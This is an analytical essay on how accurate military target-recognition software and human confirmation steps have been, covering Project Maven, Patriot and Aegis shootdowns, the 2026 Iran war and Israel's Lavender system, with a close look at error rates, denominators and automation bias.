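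Manson also reports lower figures in the book. The first models had a "detection accuracy" below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

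Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Liu and colleagues measured a similar drop when they moved vehicles into new scenes, although recognizing people in drone video is a different problem from recognizing vehicles in radar images.

The most widely repeated comparison comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 percent in snow. One summary of the article describes the objects as tanks, while *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers only to "objects".

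| Place or test | Reported figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, after the late 2017 trial | More than half of detections wrong | Share of the software's reports that were false | Kraus |
| First models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", undefined | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan | 70% | "Success rate", undefined | *Point, click, destroy* |
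| Philippines | 30% | "Success rate", undefined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | Share of objects or tanks correctly identified | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| The same, in snow | Maven about 30% | The same; no figure for soldiers | Bloomberg |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | 10 wrong detections per square kilometre | False alarms by area | *Point, click, destroy* |

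The first and last rows have a clear denominator. If more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, the positive predictive value was below 50 percent, but that value depends on how many people and vehicles were in view. The other rows lack basic information about the tests. The 60 percent figure has no accompanying false alarm rate, so a looser threshold might have raised it to 84 percent with many more false reports. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the software examined the same images, or how long the soldiers had.

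The meaning of the comparison also depends on how the soldiers use Maven's output. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, and the soldiers and the software make mistakes independently. If the soldiers examine only the objects Maven has marked, they see 60 of the tanks and recognise about 50, fewer than the 84 they would find unaided. If they search every image themselves and then look at Maven's marks, they find those 84, and the marks include almost 10 of the 16 they missed. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a tank that a soldier overlooks under a tree is likely to be hard for the software to detect too. In snow, soldiers who examined only the marked objects would see 30 of the 100 tanks.

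### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven had to deal with snow, tanks and a landscape unlike the deserts that dominated its training data. The early models did poorly with all of these, Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They also struggled with tanks that had lost their turrets. The military bought more satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. The team tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

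Results improved, and on a record day the 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine 267 locations. The US military called these "points of interest" to avoid calling them targets. In one case that Manson described on Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had reported it. Neither the daily totals nor the speed measures how many of the points were real military objects. People had also selected the points, so even a perfect list would not establish how many of the software's own detections were right.

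At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, an analyst who spent a minute on each would need almost 17 hours to clear the false detections from 100 square kilometres. The analyst would have to hurry, raise the threshold and miss more real targets, or search only places where other intelligence already suggested something was there. Soldiers can also catch a failing model before it produces large numbers of errors. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

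Recognition on board a drone is even harder, because there may be no analyst to sort the results. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked on the American drones she investigated. Maven's models, retrained on images of Chinese vessels, could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but fitting them to several types of drone was difficult. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to Military Times saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

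### The vehicle at Barisha

A correct detection can still contribute to civilian deaths. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving past, about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

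Manson's book first revealed Maven's part in the attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) presents that finding alongside Barakat's account to the broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the fatal mistake was believing that the men in the vehicle were a threat. Maven had correctly found a vehicle, so a tester would have scored the detection as a success. The percentages in the table do not cover who was inside or what they were doing. A person had to judge that during a raid, and nobody had been watching the vehicle until the software pointed it out.

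When a model's classes are too broad, people must make the finer distinctions themselves. In one early case that Manson described on Democracy Now!, Microsoft, a Maven supplier, gave up on detailed classes and built a model that recognised only "people" and "vehicles". An object could be as small as three pixels. Practised drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, and Maven's founders had hoped that software would distinguish men, women and children. Using fewer classes makes it easier to raise a model's accuracy score, but it also removes distinctions that a commander needs. Manson cautioned that this case does not represent the current models.

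### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), dates that arrival, at the Baledogle airbase, to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the following counts from the Intercept article. Deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

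| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. The rate itself is uncertain. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

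Looser rules could have caused both changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. A commander who no longer needs near certainty will approve more strikes, and a larger share of them will probably hit civilians. Faster targeting software with many false detections could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause.

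The dates do not cleanly separate the two explanations either. Some of the "before" period already fell under the new rules. And if the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven when it first arrived, they worked without it for an unknown part of the "after" period.

Later events fit the policy explanation better. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes under President Obama, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. The number fell by three quarters under Biden while Maven was spreading through the US military. The number of strikes evidently depends heavily on what a president allows, although the software may help a willing commander find more targets.

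Deaths per strike can fall rather than rise, depending on the periods compared. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars totals of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 actions under Presidents Bush and Obama, or 0.88 per action, and at least 134 deaths in 276 actions during Trump's first term, or 0.49. These totals include ground raids, and the Trump period includes most of a year before Maven, so they do not show that Maven made strikes safer. They are, however, a reason not to rely heavily on the rise from 0.39 to 0.52.

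The death counts are also disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, a woman and a child who died in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Its own internal documents tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces confirmed. The minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 for four years, so they apparently include weaker reports. A different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, also collected much of the data from before 2019, and the number of deaths found can depend on how thoroughly people look for them.

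Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, still holds despite these objections. The figures do not show that Maven increased it, and The Intercept itself says other factors contributed. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The US military may not always know whether Maven contributed to a strike. In February 2024, US aircraft hit 85 sites in Iraq and Syria in one night, and a US official later said that the military had used Maven to help choose targets. One strike probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military, when asked, could not say whether the software had contributed to that strike. Without a record of Maven's use, investigators cannot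 trace a death to a wrong detection or a wrong approval.

### The case for the software

Maven's supporters argue that it detects things people miss. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US Army article, describes it as a "digital spotter" that saves analysts from hours of watching video. American forces were once about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen.

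These cases support using the software as a second check to catch what human observers miss. But they are individual successes, reported without a count of how often the software marked an empty bush. The same ability could save the shepherd and endanger the men at Barisha, because a detection only directs attention to a person, and the outcome depends on whether somebody then recognises that person as a civilian.

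A US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and one team member insisted that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved them. Another, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System platform, told The Intercept and Airwars that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. People make terrible mistakes without software, and a system that is wrong 40 percent of the time could still prevent some of them. To test these claims, supporters would need to run the software on video from past strikes, including those that went well, and count both the mistakes it would have prevented and the ones it would have added.

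The army's best-documented gain is a saving in labour. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measures efficiency, not the share of identifications that were right. Better data handling probably explains much of the saving, because soldiers had previously gathered images, sought permission and matched weapons to targets by hand. This manual work also allowed errors that the platform may prevent.

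Fewer people handling more targets have less time for each one. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also said that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. One officer told her he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else and split the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

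## Air defence crews who had minutes or seconds to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an object that the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq. The crew fired and killed both men aboard. Eleven days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

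Shootdowns of friendly aircraft are better documented than most wrong strikes because the side that fired also has the wreckage, the witnesses and a reason to investigate. But investigators study cases that ended in a loss, and a crew that doubts a wrong label and holds its fire seldom leaves a public record. These incidents are therefore more useful for learning how a confirmation step fails than for estimating how often it does.

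### Automatic and operator-approved firing

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies objects but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes both modes from experience as an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

An operator who spends the available minute puzzling over a strange track prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which the two modes roughly match levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto, so the operator can make a false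 acceptance by doing nothing.

Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Early studies found it too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning it handled ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left crews too little time to manage each step, so they switched to automatic. The Army came out of that war very confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control every engagement.

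### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which had the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base and had just begun to descend, at about 17,900 feet.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Following the rules of engagement, they queried the object electronically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

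The software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer the electronic query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its airfield met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

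It is uncertain how long the crew could have waited. The board put the decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts it at less than 10 seconds. He gives that figure while discussing ballistic missiles, but the software had not classified the Tornado as one. Neither the board nor Hawley says when the decision time began, so the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

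The accounts also leave some doubt about the firing mode. The British summary describes a crew that decided to fire and then launched, as in semi-automatic mode, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

The electronic query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radar sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. Ground crew had found the Tornado's Mode 4 working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

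The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either if the power failure disabled its whole transponder.

The crew's query got no reply, but this added little to the software's classification, because the software had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile. An independent check would have required a wider picture of the air traffic, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

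### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had units keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The software could select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He intended only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

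The director had therefore approved an engagement without realising it. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten, and the new safeguard worked only if he remembered. A test of how well he could tell missiles from aircraft would not have revealed this danger.

In this version, the software raised a false alarm and never classified the aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report and the 2005 summary by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, both describe the F/A-18 as misclassified. The difference affects the remedy, because software better at distinguishing aircraft from missiles might still have reported the false track.

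An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. He doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley's 2007 report gives Patriot's rate of fratricide, or attacks on its own side, as 18 percent. That rate is based on the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the main combat phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The positive predictive value of a Patriot launch was therefore 82 percent.

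If each engagement had carried the same independent risk, a 95 percent confidence interval for the fratricide rate would run from about 2 to 52 percent. That is too wide to distinguish a system that rarely makes this mistake from one that makes it half the time. The assumption of equal risk is doubtful, because commanders changed the firing procedure between the first and second shootdowns.

The Defense Science Board gives two other possible denominators: the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, and the millions of times that one of the region's roughly 60 Patriot fire units could have observed a friendly aircraft. The last row below is calculated as if every unit saw every sortie once, which overstates what any unit could see.

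| Divided by | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

Patriot could look very dangerous or very safe depending on which row is used. For a pilot, the risk per sortie is more informative than the risk per engagement, although many sorties may never have come near a Patriot battery. For a commander deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation, the first row is more relevant, but it depends heavily on the number of enemy missiles. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two mistakes, the fratricide rate would have been about 2 percent with no improvement in the software or the crews.

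None of these figures is a false acceptance rate. Calculating one requires the number of friendly aircraft that the software classified as threats, including those that crews declined to engage. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board gives this number. The crews stopped none of the wrong classifications if there were only two, but 96 percent of them if there were 50.

The Board also estimated that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, so a missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of a missile than it seems. If 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and missiles never answer, a silent object is still 40 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. For a crew to be 90 percent sure that the object is a missile, its flight profile would have to be 360 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft. The ratio of aircraft to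 missiles at one place and moment could differ greatly from the average for the whole war, but the calculation shows why broad criteria were so risky when there were so many coalition aircraft in the sky.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the real failure rate may have been higher. The Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. It was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

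### Why the crews trusted the software

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how such incidents had become almost inevitable. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

They traced the problem to Patriot's design. As engineers automated more functions, operators went from running the system to supervising it. Nobody had worked out which tasks remained for them or whether they could reasonably perform those tasks. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully correct this, and the crews' training didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested the assumption.

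Training made matters worse. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills", and the British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises focused on recognising generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to the key positions.

Hawley calls the result automation bias. His team's evidence supports this as an account of the Army's culture, but is less conclusive about individual decisions. Nobody recorded what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have decided without the missile symbol. They had an unanswered IFF query, a poor view of other air traffic and rules that allowed them to fire. A careful crew that overestimated the software's accuracy could have made the same decision from the same evidence. Their mistake would then be the overestimate,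 which came from their training.

A more suspicious crew might have saved the Tornado, but the same suspicion could be dangerous when the next track is a real missile. None of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It recommended more operator control, better IFF, protected return routes for aircraft and clearer displays.

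### What the Army changed and what later tests found

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles, and the restriction prevented more fratricide. No more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody learned whether approval would have come in time to stop one. Hawley thought the short timelines often made seeking approval impractical. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

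British commanders recommended an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that work on these recommendations was under way, but it gave no figures for failures before or after.

The Army ran an operational test of its own changes, which included new software called PDB-6 and a larger command post called a Fire Coordination Center. The center was meant to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a team with a better view of the air traffic. Hawley's laboratory helped evaluate the test. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent".

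This test comes closest to measuring an effect, but it does so poorly. Hawley gives no count of errors and no comparable test of the old configuration. The soldiers had also missed their performance objectives in training, so their mistakes could have come from the design, the training or both. The testers scripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which would tend to hide errors. Even so, the test contradicts any claim that the changes had solved the problem. Hawley says the request to release the software mostly ignored the human errors.

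Later courses covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley said that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He argued that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the operator has formal authority over it.

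### The Vincennes

A crew can shoot down a harmless aircraft even when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It used Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's recorded data, which showed the Airbus climbing along a normal commercial route. In the final minutes, however, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

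The airliner was transmitting a civilian code, but an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he might have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, which the airliner had just left. They attributed the crew's mistakes largely to stress and to the expectation of an attack, which led people to interpret new information to fit the threat they expected.

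The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong machine identification, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct machine data. Telling operators to distrust their displays could therefore help in a case like the first but do harm in one like the second. In both cases, it would have been useful to check the claim about the aircraft against separate evidence. The Vincennes already had that evidence in its successive altitude readings, but somebody needed to compare them.

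The display made that comparison harder than it should have been, because the large screens did not show altitude. The crew had to read altitude from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy also began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which tested displays and training in simulators. Shootdowns of this kind are too rare to tell from accidents at sea whether such changes worked.

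Patriot's developers had years to learn from the Vincennes case. Hawley found that specialists in human performance had discussed it widely, but none of the Patriot assessments he reviewed mentioned it.

### The Gettysburg

Aegis was also the combat system on USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down a Super Hornet from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. According to the Navy's investigation, the crew had incomplete machine data and mistakenly believed the equipment was working.

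The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that as the jets returned, some messages went unacknowledged and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The system labelled two incoming Super Hornets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

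The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed a Super Hornet whose crew had ejected moments earlier. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another Super Hornet and exploded in the water. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Several sources of evidence had failed at the same time. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF display had been faulty intermittently for weeks, including showing old data and failing to match replies to the right tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know IFF was not working. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar aircraft overhead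 was having problems too.

A missing friendly signal is useful evidence only if the crew knows that the receiver works. In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, people treated an equipment failure as information about the target. The Tornado's transponder had failed without any warning to its crew, and the Gettysburg's crew did not know about their ship's faults.

Evidence of a mistake arrived during the engagement but did not stop it in time. A legal officer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A rule that lets people cancel an attack offers little protection if the missile can reach its target before they understand the warning.

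The investigators concluded that, despite the equipment faults, the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises the lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the cruiser crew's failure to back each other up forcefully. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, although the investigation describes them at length.

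The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Officials later told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. They said the IFF fault extended beyond cruisers and that engineers were still working on the software problems. TWZ gives no error rate before or after the repairs. The Navy could count how many friendly aircraft lose their "friendly" label in exercises, which would happen far more often than shootdowns, but the published accounts include no such count.

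### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March, US time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks, the largest reported friendly-fire loss of aircraft in the 2026 war. The cause was different from the one first suggested. All six crew members ejected and survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes a US Central Command statement that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

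Although that wording suggests a ground battery like the Patriot in 2003, Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the F-15Es. If this is correct, the question is what the pilot saw and what identification data the aircraft supplied. The preliminary account does not establish whether software misidentified the jets, so it cannot support a claim about automated target recognition.

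A US F-16 also went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot survived. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reports an investigation into possible friendly fire, while *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes conflicting reports about the cause. Investigators would need the firing unit's recorded tracks, IFF replies and operator actions to tell whether the first error came from a machine and whether anyone had a real chance to correct it.

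## Human review of target lists in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes or seconds because aircraft were flying towards them. Officers who reviewed target lists for Gaza and Iran mostly dealt with men at home and buildings that had stood for years, so their time for each review depended largely on how many targets their commanders wanted. In Gaza, one Israeli officer told a reporter that he spent about 20 seconds on each name that the Lavender system had marked. In Iran, American missiles hit a school that a US database still listed as part of a naval base, although several reviews had given people a chance to correct the record.

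Both cases depended on a confirmation step, though neither is ATR in the narrow sense of software that finds vehicles in images. Lavender classified people from intelligence records, and human analysts had classified the building in Iran years earlier.

### What Lavender scored

Nearly all public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Abraham (2024) reported their accounts in *‘Lavender’* for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared them with the Guardian before publication. According to the Guardian article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, all six said Lavender had played a central role in the war. Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, developed the software.

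Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for people who resembled them. It scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham also describes a 2021 book on targeting software whose author he identified as the commander of Unit 8200. The book's examples of useful clues include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which many people in a war zone do for ordinary reasons.

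Someone has to set a threshold to turn the scores into a target list. Four of the six sources said the list had at one stage reached 37,000 men. One officer told Abraham that the number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The training data could have produced the same mistake. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on data that labels civilian employees as militants can apply the same label, and a tester who uses the same definition will count the result as correct.

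### Where the 90 percent came from

About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking each identification in depth. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff had first examined by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The reported 10 percent error rate is the rest of that sample.

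The 90 percent is therefore a positive predictive value. It does not measure how many militants Lavender missed, or what share of Gaza's civilians it wrongly marked. If the figure held for all 37,000 men on the list, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation.

Sampling error is a minor source of doubt, since a result of 90 percent from a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 87 to 93 percent. The evidence the staff used to check Lavender's marks matters more. They presumably consulted intelligence files, but Abraham does not say which, or whether those files contained the same phone and location data that had produced the scores. If so, the staff could have repeated some of Lavender's errors and counted them as correct.

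"Affiliated with Hamas" is also a looser standard than "fights for Hamas", because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. The published accounts do not cover how the staff scored such people, so fewer than 90 percent of the marked men could have been fighters.

The figure would also have changed with the threshold. Suppose the army lowered the threshold to add 10,000 names to a list of 37,000 that was 90 percent correct, and half of the new names were right. About 81 percent of the longer list would be correct. An officer who still quoted the original test result would understate the error rate by almost half.

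Israeli intelligence may since have acquired better evidence for such a test. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified database naming 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the two military wings. The database apparently drew on documents seized in Gaza. The staff had checked their sample before Israel began its main ground invasion there. Comparing the documents with Lavender's earlier marks could reveal errors that were not visible in surveillance data, but the articles did not report such a comparison.

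The database reportedly listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when Gaza's health authorities counted 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military called the published figures incorrect. Even if they are right, they cover the whole war and cannot give an error rate for Lavender, because many strikes had nothing to do with the system and a strike on a correctly identified fighter may also kill his family.

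### A check of about 20 seconds

Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, an officer who wanted to attack a person at home had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior operative, then establish where he lived and when he was there. For the junior suspects on Lavender's list, the army required officers to check only that the target was a man, which they often did by listening to the target's voice. Because the military wings had no women in their ranks, a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake.

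One source spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Longreads (2024) excerpts a passage in which a source calls the staff a "rubber stamp". Officers did not have to ask why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence.

The voice is new evidence, but only about the target's sex. The table shows how the check applies to errors that the sources described.

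| Error | Could hearing a man's or woman's voice reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked a woman | Yes |
| A woman now uses an operative's old phone | Yes, if the officer hears her |
| A man now uses an operative's old phone | No |
| The man has the same name and nickname as an operative | No |
| He is a relative, police officer or civil defence worker whose communications resemble an operative's | No |
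| He is an operative but has left the house | No |
| More civilians are in the house than planners expected | No |

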